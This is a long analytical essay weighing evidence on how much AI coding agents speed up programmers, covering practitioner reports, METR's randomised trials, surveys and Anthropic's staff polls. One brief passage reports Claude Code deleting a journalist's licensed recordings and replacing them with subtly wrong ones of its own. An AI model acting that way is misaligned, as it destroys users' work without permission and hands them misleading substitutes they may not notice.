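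Days earlier he had published a more technical account, *My GPT-5.3-Codex Review* (2026), under the heading "Full Autonomy Has Arrived". It is almost as enthusiastic as the essay but describes a quite different way of working. In the essay, he tells the model roughly what an app should look like and lets it figure out the design. In the review, he writes "extremely detailed prompts" and defines pass-or-fail tests before running the model, which he says is weak at visual design and has broken some of his AI agents. He also calls GPT-5 a "phase change" and Opus 4.5 a big leap, so by the test of false alarms he would probably have announced something in February anyway.

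Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, objected in *About that Matt Shumer post that has nearly 50 million views* that Shumer gave no data on reliability. Shumer had cited METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete, but did not mention that they use a 50% success rate, or that METR had found that programmers can think they have saved time when they have lost it. Marcus also recalled an earlier model of Shumer's whose claimed results didn't replicate. He cited the journalist Kelsey Piper, who found Claude Code sometimes perfect and sometimes maddening. It once deleted recordings of English sounds that she had permission to use and replaced them with subtly wrong ones of its own.

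Marcus nevertheless agreed that something had changed and that users could let the newest systems run more freely. Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI, but that's the only thing Shumer got right*, similarly accepted the claim about complex tasks but called the rest of Shumer's essay irresponsible. Marcus's concession should influence a forecaster more than Shumer's essay does, because Marcus had strong reasons to withhold it. It rests partly on the experience of a friend, a good coder, who told him that an agent given a description would *sometimes* return the right answer. The friend thought this made agents more dangerous, because people stop checking work that is nearly always right.

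### How steady improvement can feel sudden

Shumer compares the change to noticing that water has been rising around you and has reached your chest. Willison's invisible line is a similar idea, and simple arithmetic shows how it could work.

Suppose a task has 50 steps, the agent must get every one right, and its errors are independent. If it succeeds at each step with probability p, it finishes the task with probability p⁵⁰. Raising p from 98% to 99% lifts that from about 36% to 61%. The same improvement looks quite different to people with shorter or longer tasks:

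| Success at each step | 10-step task | 50-step task | 200-step task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | under 0.01% |
| 98% | 82% | 36% | 2% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.5% | 95% | 78% | 37% |

Usage can change even more abruptly than the success rate, because users delegate when they expect it to save time. Suppose a job takes four hours by hand, and explaining it to an agent and checking the result takes two. If the agent fails, the user still has to do the job by hand. At a 36% success rate, delegating takes about 4.6 hours on average, so it wastes time. At 61% it takes about 3.6 hours, so it saves time. A gain of one percentage point in reliability per step could therefore move a user from rarely delegating such jobs to always delegating them, much as Karpathy did between November and December.

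People with different tasks should cross this line at different times, and to some extent they did. *Agentic Engineering* reports that "everything changed" on 25 November, again on 16 December, and twice more in February. Willison barely noticed Opus 4.5 on his weekend project, which fits the small gains in the table's first column. By October 2026 he had written about another inflection point, for making games.

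The arithmetic is a simplification, because agents can notice and fix their mistakes. If an agent repairs a fraction c of its errors, its effective error rate per step is (1 − p)(1 − c). An agent that gets 98% of steps right and repairs half its mistakes does as well as one that gets 99% right and repairs none. Good tests can therefore enable an agent to complete tasks it would otherwise fail, without any change in the model. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, argues in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* that if an agent reliably recovers from errors, there may be no length of task at which it breaks down, and each doubling of the length it can handle should come more easily than the one before.

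A programmer's report that agents suddenly started working is good evidence of how capable agents have become at that programmer's tasks. It is weak evidence that progress has sped up, because we would expect such reports under steady progress too. A forecaster who already believed in a steady trend should be careful not to add a jump to it just because users felt one.

### Harnesses, the holiday and other people

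The threshold explanation still requires a cause for the rise in p. Lambert suspected that the harness was partly responsible, and there is decent evidence for this. OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released on 19 November, could keep working past its memory limit by repeatedly condensing the history of its task, and Claude Code already did something similar. Willison's unfinished weekend project also fits, because he did not slow down when he changed the model and kept the harness. However, the developer with the million-line codebase found that Opus beat Sonnet on the same job. The two models may have run in different versions of the harness. Settling the question would require running the old model in the new harness and the new model in the old one, on tasks hard enough to show a difference.

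For a forecaster interested in what agents can do, a gain from the harness counts as much as a gain from the model, but the two may have different consequences for future progress. A company that has just discovered a much better harness may not find another next year, although Greenblatt thought that fairly simple harness improvements could still help a lot.

Fowler's more mundane explanation is that the Christmas break gave people who had been too busy at work a couple of weeks to try the new models. If so, many people were reporting when they discovered an ability that might have existed for months. They were also probably describing holiday projects, which tend to be small and new, and in which mistakes matter little. This explanation fits someone like Ashworth, who checked on AI tools only occasionally. It is a poor fit for Lambert and Karpathy, who had already used agents for months,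 and for the writer Paul Ford, who told *New York Times* readers that Claude Code "suddenly got much better" in November.

Novelty may have added to the excitement. Bowley's *AI Is still making code worse* summarises a Carnegie Mellon study of software projects that adopted the coding tool Cursor. For a month or two they produced more code than similar projects that hadn't adopted it, but by the third month their output was back to normal. Most of the winter's reports came within three months of the releases, so they could also describe a temporary gain. Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, is a modest counterexample. Willison noted that Lütke's public coding picked up in December and stayed up through February, well after the holiday.

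Enthusiasm for coding agents also "moves from person to person", according to *Lessons from 2025*, a review of the year by the consultancy EQ Engineered. Its author had overlooked Claude Code until a fellow developer sent an email about it. Published accounts also rely on other people's opinions. Fowler quotes Willison, and LeadDev quotes Willison alongside Gergely Orosz, another popular writer on software, who called the releases a tipping point. In *Well, That Happened Fast*, the blogger treeofwoe relies heavily on the reputation of institutions, comparing anyone who dismisses Sequoia's opinion on AGI to a driver who ignores the GPS. Together, these sources include perhaps three people who tested anything.

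Contagion explains the volume of the praise better than its content. It could have led a hundred people to try an agent in the same week, and some of them to overrate it, but it is much less likely to explain specific results such as the conversion of a 2,000-line test suite or the solution to Knuth's problem. I doubt the reports have a single cause. The models and harnesses probably both improved enough to handle many ordinary tasks, and I think the holiday and other users' enthusiasm made a few months' progress look like a few weeks'.

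### Greenblatt's large software tasks

Greenblatt's account is also testimony, but he organised his work more like an experiment. He wrote a harness that coordinates several agents and used it on two software projects that he estimated would take people 3 to 30 years of work. A program could check the results of both easily and with few resources. He also tried the harness on a hard problem in AI research and development, some of METR's less well-specified tasks and a search for security flaws. He began each software project with an hour or two's worth of written guidance, much of it reused.

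The agents did what looked to him like 3 to 12 months of useful work on the software projects. One result came close to a large commercial program or beat it in some respects, but had bugs and missing features. The other was impressive but mostly worse than the best free alternative. The full projects would have taken years, so the agents did between 1% and a third of the total labour, depending on which ends of his estimates one uses. Their code quality was low and they often stopped too early, so he had to remind them to keep going and clean up.

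The agents did much worse on the AI research problem. They made about as much progress as a strong human professional would make in a few days to a little over a week. They had few good ideas, chose badly among them, and spent much of their time making small adjustments or waiting for experiments to finish.

Greenblatt attributes the difference to how easily the agent can check its own work. On the software projects, it could write a large set of tests and then improve the program against them for as long as the budget allowed, so a bad decision rarely did lasting damage. Research offers fewer such checks, and agents' judgement was improving more slowly than their general ability to complete tasks. Choosing the right experiment is a large part of what a Superhuman AI Researcher must do, so it is hard to forecast the date of that milestone from a coding demonstration.

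He also raised his probability that AI would fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a bit below 30%, which slightly more than doubles the odds. That change reflects two rounds of better-than-expected models and an expected increase in computing power, as well as his own runs. He admitted he had been wrong to expect agents' 50% time horizon (the length of task, in human working time, at which they succeed half the time) to be about four times longer on easily checked software than on METR's tasks. He now thought it was about 20 times longer.

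He kept the exact software tasks secret, so outsiders can't inspect the results, and because he works on the dangers of AI, he may find short timelines easier to believe. But he got similar results across several runs with different prompts and harness settings, and he reported the failures at length. Readers can also compare his surprise with his earlier forecast. Shumer's essay would have been far more useful if he had written it this way, though far fewer people would have read it.

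### AutoGPT and Devin

Programmers had been excited about agents before. In spring 2023, AutoGPT, a free program that ran GPT-4 in a loop so it could choose its own next steps, became one of the most popular projects on the code-sharing site GitHub within weeks. Users soon found that it tended to repeat itself without making progress. A year later, the startup Cognition presented Devin as an AI software engineer. *Agents Write Code Faster, Cheaper* reports that Devin raised the best score on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, from 1.96% to 13.86%. This was a big improvement on the benchmark, but Devin still failed about six problems in seven.

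Karpathy had worked on an even earlier attempt at OpenAI, an agent that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse. This was years before language models were good enough to support such an agent. He told Patel that the field had tried to build full agents too early several times.

Each wave included people who announced that autonomy had arrived, and Shumer's essay would not have stood out in 2023. The winter of 2025–26 differed because many of the more careful witnesses described their own daily work instead of a demonstration, and several had publicly doubted agents a few months before. They also kept using agents. Cherny was still writing no code by hand in June, and Tornhill, who had typed code for decades, had not gone back to it when Fowler quoted him in May.

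## Controlled trials: reported speed against measured speed

A randomised trial measures how long programmers' work would take without AI, which they can otherwise only guess. Researchers randomly assign each task to allow or forbid AI, then compare how long the two groups of tasks take. METR has run two such trials with experienced programmers. In the first, AI slowed the programmers down, though they thought it was saving them time. In the second, so many avoided working without AI that METR no longer trusted the comparison.

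### The first trial

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) paid 16 developers $150 an hour to work on open-source projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code.

Each developer listed real jobs that the project needed, such as bug fixes and new features, and split up any likely to take more than two hours. The developer then forecast how long each job would take with and without AI. After that, a simulated coin flip decided for each job whether the developer could use AI. Defining the jobs before this assignment matters because AI can inflate a count of finished jobs or lines of code without anyone getting more done, for instance by writing wordier code.

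On tasks where AI was allowed, the developers could use any AI tool or none. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best coding models available in February and March 2025, when most of the work took place. They reported their own hours and usually recorded their screens.

The developers completed 246 jobs, 136 of them with AI allowed. Becker and colleagues estimated the effect with this equation:

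log(time taken) = a + b × AI + d × log(forecast time without AI) + error

The variable AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, so e^b − 1 is the proportional change in time from allowing AI. Including the forecast corrects for difficulty. By chance, the AI jobs were slightly harder, and developers had expected them to take 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 for the others. With this correction, jobs took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). Without it, they took 34% longer.

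The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. After the study, they estimated that it had cut it by 20%, so they still had the direction of the effect wrong, and weeks of doing the work had barely changed their minds. Becker and colleagues also asked 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts to predict the result from a detailed description of the trial. Their predictions were even less accurate. On average, the economists predicted a 39% reduction in time and the machine learning experts predicted 38%.

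### Why AI slowed them down

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, so they used it when they shouldn't have. They also knew their projects so well that it had little to add. The projects were large and complicated, and the tools were unreliable. Finally, much of what developers needed to know about the code wasn't written down, such as which odd-looking line had to stay because of older data.

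The AI's unreliability is the easiest of these factors to see in the records. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the code changes that Cursor generated. In the labelled recordings of tasks where AI was allowed, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and about 4% waiting for it. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then threw the code away and wrote it himself.

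The slowdown was also larger on tasks in which developers rated themselves expert. By contrast, a developer who had never used Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when someone saves a change to a project) thought AI had saved him three hours on them. The researchers treat these comparisons as only suggestive because they divide an already small trial into smaller groups.

The trial's data make several less interesting explanations for the slowdown unlikely. Times measured from screen recordings showed almost the same slowdown as the times developers reported. Developers who used similar editors with and without AI were also slower with it, so an unfamiliar editor wasn't the cause. Of 54 labelled recordings of jobs where AI wasn't allowed, only three showed a developer using it.

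Inexperience with the tools is harder to dismiss as an explanation for the slowdown. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. The only developer known at publication to have more than 50 hours of practice seemed to be about 25% faster with AI, which suggested that the others might speed up with practice. A second developer later told the researchers that he'd had over 100 hours of practice before the trial. He had been slower with AI, and including him moved the estimated speedup for experienced users to roughly zero. Two developers are too few to show whether inexperience caused the slowdown.

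The researchers thought their result was compatible with large gains on small new projects or in unfamiliar code, and they expected that more reliable models could speed up even these developers. The study describes early 2025 and is now mainly useful as a test of how well people can judge their own speed.

### Feeling faster

Nate Rush, one of the trial's leaders, told Davison in *Does AI really make coding faster?* that their work doesn't fully explain why the developers misjudged their speed so badly. The best clue may be that work can feel easier without taking less time. Some developers said that working with AI felt easier, though others noticed no difference, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial ended. A person who supervises an agent for two hours may be less tired than after typing for an hour and a half, and may remember the work as having taken less time.

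Although they were wrong about whether AI saved them time on average, they could tell which jobs it would help with more. AI didn't slow them down on the jobs where they predicted the largest time savings, and the slowdown grew steadily as the predicted savings shrank. Their forecasts of how long each job would take also had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times.

People also sometimes underestimate how much AI speeds them up. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) contrasts METR's result with an earlier trial of GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as one types. Freelancers who used it to write a very basic web server, a standard exercise, finished 56% faster but guessed that their gain was only about 35%. That exercise is far simpler than repairing a million-line project with strict rules.

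### The second trial, and its minus signs

In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer tools and more developers. METR (2026) published the results in February 2026, with data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, 10 of whom had taken part in the first trial. The method was the same, but the pay had fallen to $50 an hour. The 47 new developers worked on a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones.

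The returning developers' tasks took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits' tasks took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

METR writes these results as −18% and −4% because it measures the change in time taken, so a minus sign means that tasks took less time with AI. It also called them "speedups" of −18% and −4%, which in ordinary English would be slowdowns. At least one review of the research, *Vibe Coding* (2026), describes the returning developers' result as essentially unchanged from the first trial, although it had changed from a slowdown to a speedup.

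It is safer to convert everything to speed uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies the speed of work. If AI changes the time work takes by a fraction S, the speed uplift is 1/(1 + S). An uplift of 1x means no effect.

| | Change in time | Speed uplift | 95% interval for uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, developers' forecast | −24% | 1.32x | |
| First trial, developers' later belief | −20% | 1.25x | |
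| First trial, measured | +19% | 0.84x | 0.72x to 0.98x |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | 1.22x | 0.92x to 1.61x |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | 1.04x | 0.92x to 1.18x |

Both of the second trial's intervals include 1x, so neither result rules out that AI made no difference. The evidence for a change between the trials is somewhat stronger. If we treat the two estimates as independent, the gap between 0.84x and 1.22x is a little over two standard errors, which chance would rarely produce. But this compares all 16 original developers with the 10 who came back for a third of the pay, who may have been atypical from the start.

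The new recruits' smaller gain is also odd, because the first trial suggested that AI would help more on smaller and newer projects like some of theirs. This could be chance, or the tasks on which they would have gained most may never have entered the trial, as METR came to suspect.

### Why METR distrusted its own figures

The main problem was that more developers than before refused to take part, saying they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Developers who expect the most from AI have the most reason to refuse. If their expectations are even roughly right, the trial lost the people with the largest gains, and its estimate of uplift is too low.

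Of the developers who did take part, 30% to 50% told METR that they hadn't submitted some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Leaving out a few such tasks can hide almost all of the time AI saves. Suppose a developer has eight two-hour tasks on which AI makes no difference, and two that it cuts from 20 hours to 2. AI reduces the total from 56 hours to 20, but if the developer submits only the eight, the trial will measure no effect.

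The pay cut probably made both problems worse, because a developer might risk having to do a tedious job by hand for $150 an hour but not for $50. So the pay cut also probably lowered the estimate. It makes the two trials harder to compare as well, because some of the extra refusals may be due to the lower pay and not to better AI.

When agents ran side by side, developers often did something unrelated while an agent worked, and then found it hard to report how long the original task had taken. A developer can make AI look slower than it was by counting, for example, the full two hours that the agent ran, or faster by counting only the ten minutes spent typing instructions and leaving out the time lost switching between tasks.

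A trial that assigns one task at a time probably understates what several agents can do together. Amy Deng of METR (2026) found some support for this in 5,305 records of Claude Code sessions from seven of METR's technical staff. She had a language model estimate how long each piece of work would have taken an experienced engineer, then compared that with the time the person actually spent. The ratios of estimated to actual time ranged from about 1.5x to 13x. The person with the highest ratio averaged more than two main agents running at once, while everyone else averaged much closer to one. Deng regards these ratios as soft upper limits on uplift, because people choose tasks that suit the agent and some of the work wasn't worth doing by hand.

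METR also noticed some smaller problems. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks assigned without AI, and one finished none of them. If developers abandon the most painful of these tasks, the quicker ones remain in the comparison, which again makes AI look worse. Some developers also wrote different amounts of documentation or tests depending on whether they had AI, which could bias the result in either direction.

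Most of these errors make the measured uplift too small. METR concluded that its figures were probably a lower bound for these developers, and forecasters have since treated the 1.04x figure as one. METR also thought that refusal and withholding affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the error, but that minority may include the heaviest users of agents, who matter most for a forecast about AI research. It thought that AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but called its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) is more confident about the direction, saying that the data suggest a material acceleration.

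### What a refusal is worth

A developer's refusal to work without AI is evidence of how much they value it, especially when refusing means giving up pay. The trial paid developers to improve their own projects in ways they had chosen themselves. At METR's rate of $50 an hour, the developer who avoided a 20-hour task that AI could do in 2 hours was, on paper, giving up $900 to save 18 hours. That is more convincing than a post praising agents, because the person posting gives up nothing.

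People value the tools, though perhaps for reasons other than speed. One participant in the second trial compared working the old way to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to taking an Uber, which is a complaint about effort as much as time. Most participants in the first trial kept using Cursor even though it had slowed most of them down, and one told the researchers that he probably wouldn't return because he didn't want to give up AI on half his work. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites an older experiment in which most people preferred Copilot although it improved neither their speed nor their success. People may also get worse at programming by hand as they do less of it, which would make AI harder to give up even if it didn't improve.

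The increase in refusals is more informative than any single refusal. AI tools were already pleasant to use in early 2025, when nobody raised the issue during recruitment, so comfort alone doesn't explain why refusals became a serious obstacle within a year. Better agents probably explain part of the increase. The pay cut explains another part, and METR can't separate the two effects.

### Which tasks and which developers

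An average gain of 4% or 18% could come from a small gain for everyone or a large gain for a few. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) used METR's published data to look for such differences. AI reduced the time taken by 6% overall, by 12% on tasks where the developer had predicted it would save at least an hour, and by 5% on the rest. So in both trials, AI did better on the tasks where developers had expected it to.

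TFD also fitted a model that lets the effect vary by developer, and the largest estimated effect was a 25% reduction. This is the largest of dozens of noisy estimates, so luck probably contributed to it. Still, no developer's estimate comes close to the speedup reported by users who say that agents have made them several times faster.

To see how much selection might matter, TFD assumed that half of the work was missing and that it resembled the upper end of what METR had observed. This gave a reduction in time of about 20%, or an uplift of 1.25x. TFD chose assumptions that favour large gains and doesn't offer the figure as a best guess, but the true gain could still be larger. Assuming that half the work was missing is generous, since the 30–50% in METR's report is the share of developers who withheld *some* tasks. But assuming that the missing tasks resemble the observed ones may be much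 too cautious. People withheld exactly the kind of job that shrinks from 20 hours to 2, a 90% reduction, and analysing the remaining tasks can't recover those jobs.

### Trials since then

Two newer experiments avoid the problem of withheld tasks by giving everyone the same task, an approach METR has also considered. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, had developers learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without an AI assistant. According to InfoQ (2026), the 52 participants were mostly junior engineers, and those with AI finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that was not statistically significant. The AI group also understood the library less well afterwards. The researchers work at Anthropic, so a result unfavorable to AI assistants deserves some extra weight.

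In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) gave 54 computer science students 50 minutes to build a variant of tic-tac-toe as a web page. The study compared an agent that edited the student's code directly with a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets. Students with the agent worked faster and more accurately, but knew much less about their own code when questioned. Most of their advantage disappeared when they then had to add features without the agent. They still preferred the agent, but unlike METR's developers, they noticed the drawback and rated their own understanding as weaker.

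Neither experiment provides much evidence about the agents that excited programmers in the winter of 2025–26. Balepur and colleagues used GPT-4.1, a model from the spring of 2025, and both experiments used short tasks and mostly inexperienced people. METR's second trial began three months before Opus 4.5 came out, so much of its data probably comes from older models too. As of mid-November 2026, METR's *Notes*, its running list of less polished research, contains no third developer trial. Its entries on productivity rely instead on session records, amounts of merged code and public programming contests.

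### No standard discount

The error in the first trial can't serve as a general correction factor for programmers' claims. The developers believed their uplift was 1.25x, but it was 0.84x, so they overestimated by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing the Copilot freelancers' guesses by 1.5 would have made them worse, since they were already too low. The second trial can't supply a better factor, because METR doesn't trust its measurement of the true uplift. METR says only that some developers reported very high speedups and that such reports can be quite unreliable.

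How much these trials undermine a reported speedup depends on its size. If a programmer says that AI makes her 20% faster, METR's trial is a good reason to doubt that she is faster at all, because its participants reported the same speedup when they were actually slower. If she says that it makes her ten times faster, she would have to be wrong by a factor of ten for there to be no gain, and neither METR's trial nor the Copilot trial found an error anywhere near that large. However, nobody has properly tested people who make such claims, and they are probably the people least willing to have their access to AI assigned at random.

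A programmer's comparisons between tasks deserve more trust than her estimate of the overall speedup. The developers in METR's trial could tell which jobs AI suited, even though they were wrong about how it affected their speed overall. So if a programmer reports that agents now handle database migrations but still make a mess of the payment system, a forecaster can take that fairly seriously, but should be much more careful with her claim that they have doubled her output.

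## Surveys and staff polls on productivity

Surveys can reach some of the heavy AI users that METR's second trial lost, because programmers who refuse to give up AI for a trial will usually still answer questions about it. Surveys also cost far less than trials. However, respondents have to imagine how their work would have gone without AI, and the developers in METR's first trial were bad at that even after weeks of working with and without it.

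### METR's survey of 349 technical workers

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. On average they had programmed for 12 years but had used AI agents for only seven months. Half regularly used Claude Code.

METR found most of the participants through GitHub, university and conference directories, X, and its own staff and their contacts. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, though the rate was much higher among its staff and their contacts. METR paid about 70% of the participants, an average of $200 each, which may have attracted some people without strong feelings about AI. Even so, people who finish a long survey about AI may have thought about it more than most or hold unusual views, so we can learn little from the results about programmers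 in general.

METR asked about both speed uplift and value uplift. Value uplift is how much more valuable AI makes a person's work as a whole, in the eyes of the person, the team or its leaders. There was one question about speed and three about value:

- How many months would it have taken you, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's?
- If your team had to replace you with people just like you but without AI, how many would it need?
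- What fraction of the value of your work would you have produced without AI?

The median answer for speed was 3x, and the medians for value ranged from 1.4x to 2x, depending on the question. For one of the value questions, METR also asked about other years. The median answers were a recalled uplift of 1.3x for March 2025, a current uplift of 2x for March 2026 and an expected uplift of 2.5x for March 2027. The typical respondent therefore thought the uplift had grown by about half in the past year and would grow by only a quarter in the next, so they did not expect the gains to accelerate.

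### Why speed and value differ

Suppose a scientist spends 36 hours of a 40-hour week on her usual research, which AI doesn't speed up. In the other four hours, she and an agent build a website to display her data, which would have taken her 120 hours by hand. Without AI, everything she did that week would have taken 156 hours, so her speed uplift is 3.9x.

But she would never have spent three weeks on a website. If her team thinks the website is worth as much as eight hours of her research, she produced 44 hours' worth of value in 40 hours, a value uplift of 1.1x. The speedup on the work she would have done anyway is 1x. The 3.9x figure comes from METR's example, and I added the eight-hour value for the website.

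People take on some tasks because AI has made them easy. Anthropic's study of its own staff found that 8.6% of the tasks they gave Claude Code were small fixes they would normally have put off. Adding up the hours those fixes would have taken by hand gives a large total, but nobody had thought the fixes worth that time.

Speed can also understate the value of AI, for instance when AI lets someone do important work they couldn't do before. But METR expects speed to overstate value on the whole, and was surprised that the gap in its survey wasn't larger. One possible reason is that respondents kept thinking about speed when METR asked about value, in which case even the value figures are too high.

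Value uplift matters more to a forecaster, because AI research advances when people get more useful research done, and extra output such as dashboards may not help. Value uplift is still only a proxy for a company's progress, which also depends on how the company organises its work and on what AI does without any employee's help.

### Are the answers believable?

METR couldn't observe anyone's true uplift, so it checked whether the answers were consistent with each other. Someone who would need two months without AI to match last month's work should also say that they would have produced half the value without it, but these two questions gave noticeably different results. METR also expected higher numbers when it asked people how many copies of themselves the team would need, because several people lose time coordinating, but it didn't clearly find this. The correlations between the value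 answers were moderate.

METR discarded 10 of its original 359 respondents because they gave too many contradictory or impossible answers. This standard was lenient, since only about a third of respondents had no flagged answers. The most common problem was that the shares of working time people reported for different activities added up to far more than 100%. A stricter standard would have left most of the main results unchanged, though it could have changed the median for speed.

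Consistent answers can still be wrong. The survey's respondents recalled 1.3x for March 2025, which is close to what the developers in METR's first trial believed at about that time, when AI was actually slowing them down. The two groups were different people doing different work, so the trial doesn't show that the survey's respondents were wrong about 2025.

METR also looked closely at the seven people who answered 10x or more to at least two of the value questions. Two had published work that METR could inspect, and METR was confident that both had overstated their gains. Two others described agents doing things that METR found somewhat hard to believe. One seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR thought this increased speed or quantity more than value. The last two gave too little detail to judge. METR did not confirm any tenfold gain in value, though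 some valuable work may have stayed private.

A more indirect check was to ask what people would give up to keep their AI tools. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep access for a month. That seems roughly consistent with a large uplift, but METR considers it weak evidence. Nobody actually had to pay, and some respondents offered more than their entire salary, as estimated by Claude Opus 4.6 from their employer and location. Employees are also the wrong people to ask, because an employer gets most of the benefit when someone's work doubles in value.

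METR's own staff reported the lowest value uplift of any group it studied. METR offers four possible explanations:

- They know that people overestimated AI's help in the first trial, so they lower their answers and get closer to the truth.
- They know about that result and lower their answers too far.
- They do different work from the other respondents.
- They have less freedom to switch to work on which AI would add the most value.

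METR leans weakly toward the first explanation, which is also the most flattering to its staff. The survey can't distinguish it from the second, because both predict low answers and differ only in the true uplift they imply. If either of the last two is right, the staff may be accurate about themselves, but their answers are weak evidence about anyone else. The low answers seem unlikely to come from an inability to use agents, since METR's records of its staff's Claude Code sessions show time savings. I would give the staff's answers some extra weight, because the staff had the most reason to think about how such answers go wrong.

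Even after these checks, METR thinks averages as high as the ones it found could be right. It also thinks people might have given lower figures if they had thought for longer. A forecaster can reasonably conclude that many skilled users believe AI has made their work considerably more valuable, and that they believe this more strongly than they did about 2025, but the true uplift could still be well below 2x.

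### Anthropic's polls, from 1.5x to 12x

Anthropic has repeatedly polled its staff and published several of the results in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. The reported productivity uplift rose eightfold in a little over a year.

| Date | Model | Respondents | Reported uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 132 engineers and researchers | 1.5x |
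| November 2025 | Opus 4.5 | Fewer than 20, all heavy users | Median 2x, mean above 3x |
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | 16 | Mean 2.5x, range 1.3x to 8x |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | 130, in a Slack poll | About 4x |
| Mid-2026 | Mythos 5 | Number not reported | About 6x |
| October 2026 | Unreleased model | Number not reported | About 12x |

In August 2025, Anthropic described the gain as a "productivity boost" of 50%, and its system cards in 2026 used the term "productivity uplift". Either phrase could refer to speed or value, so it is unclear which people were estimating. METR suspects that they counted how long all their AI-assisted tasks would have taken without AI. In the example of the scientist and her website, that method gives 3.9x instead of 1.1x.

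The 4x figure for Mythos Preview illustrates the difficulty. Anthropic wrote that it took the figure seriously and found it "consistent with our own internal experience of the model". Redwood Research, a nonprofit, examined what the figure could mean in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. On one straightforward reading, Anthropic would be just as happy to give up its AI if every technical employee could instead do four hours' work in each hour without tiring. Redwood said it would radically shorten its forecasts if this were true.

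That same April, Anthropic surveyed its employees about how their work had changed. According to Inc. Russia, only 27% said Claude had made them more productive, and 20% said their job had shifted from doing tasks to managing several copies of Claude. Since technical employees averaged 4x, more than 27% of the staff probably saw a gain, but people were probably describing changes in their own words and many didn't mention productivity. Survey results can depend heavily on how the question is asked.

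The 12x figure became public through METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an outside investigation with access to company data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* attributes the figure to informal Slack polls and interviews, in which users of the company's most capable internal model said they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports instead that staff said they could work *up to* 12 times faster, which is a maximum rather than an average and refers to speed rather than productivity. Neither article gives the number of respondents or the exact question.

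According to Infobae, METR regarded these polls as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers and because an individual's productivity gain is not the same as the company's. Arithmetic supports the second objection. Someone who does the same job 12 times as fast would finish what used to be a 40-hour week in 3 hours and 20 minutes. If meetings, waiting for experiments and reading colleagues' work used to take longer than that each week, and AI hasn't shortened them, a 12x gain on the old job is impossible, however quickly AI does the rest. Inc. Russia reports that meeting time at Anthropic rose by 16% per technical employee over the year, and that the company sees human attention and judgement as a limit on its productivity.

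So most of those who reported 12x were probably counting many tasks they wouldn't otherwise have done. Some of these may be very valuable, such as experiments that nobody had time to run before. But METR estimated that Anthropic as a whole was improving its models about twice as fast as before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes METR as calling the staff's reports of dramatic uplift "challenging to interpret", though consistent with AI having doubled the pace of progress.

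Part of the rise over time may also come from changes in who answered. Anthropic polled a fairly broad group in August 2025 and heavy users that November, and the October 2026 figure covers only people using the most capable internal model. Employees who get little from that model may use another one and drop out of the average. In the smallest polls, one high answer can noticeably raise the mean. Leaving out one person who reported 8x for Opus 4.6 lowers the mean from 2.5x to about 2.2x for the remaining 15.

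I still think the direction of the series is informative, because exaggeration by a constant factor would not explain an eightfold rise in staff's answers. But the rise reflects changes in the respondents and their work as well as better models, so extrapolating it to a date assumes that all three trends will continue.

### The survey in Anthropic's February risk report

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. The company's usual autonomy tests had become too easy to settle the question, so it relied mainly on the same survey of 16 employees that produced the 2.5x figure. The important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and harness.

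METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, criticizes that survey in detail. The lowest answer available to employees was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so all 16 would have ticked the same box whether they thought the chance was 1% or 40%, which is an enormous difference for a risk of catastrophe.

The survey's wording may also have biased answers downward. Anthropic named the survey after ASL-4, a stricter level of its safety rules, and told respondents at the start that their answers would help rule that level in or out. It put the question in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considered the survey's title and opening a fairly minor problem, but thought the table's label might lead people to understate what the model could do.

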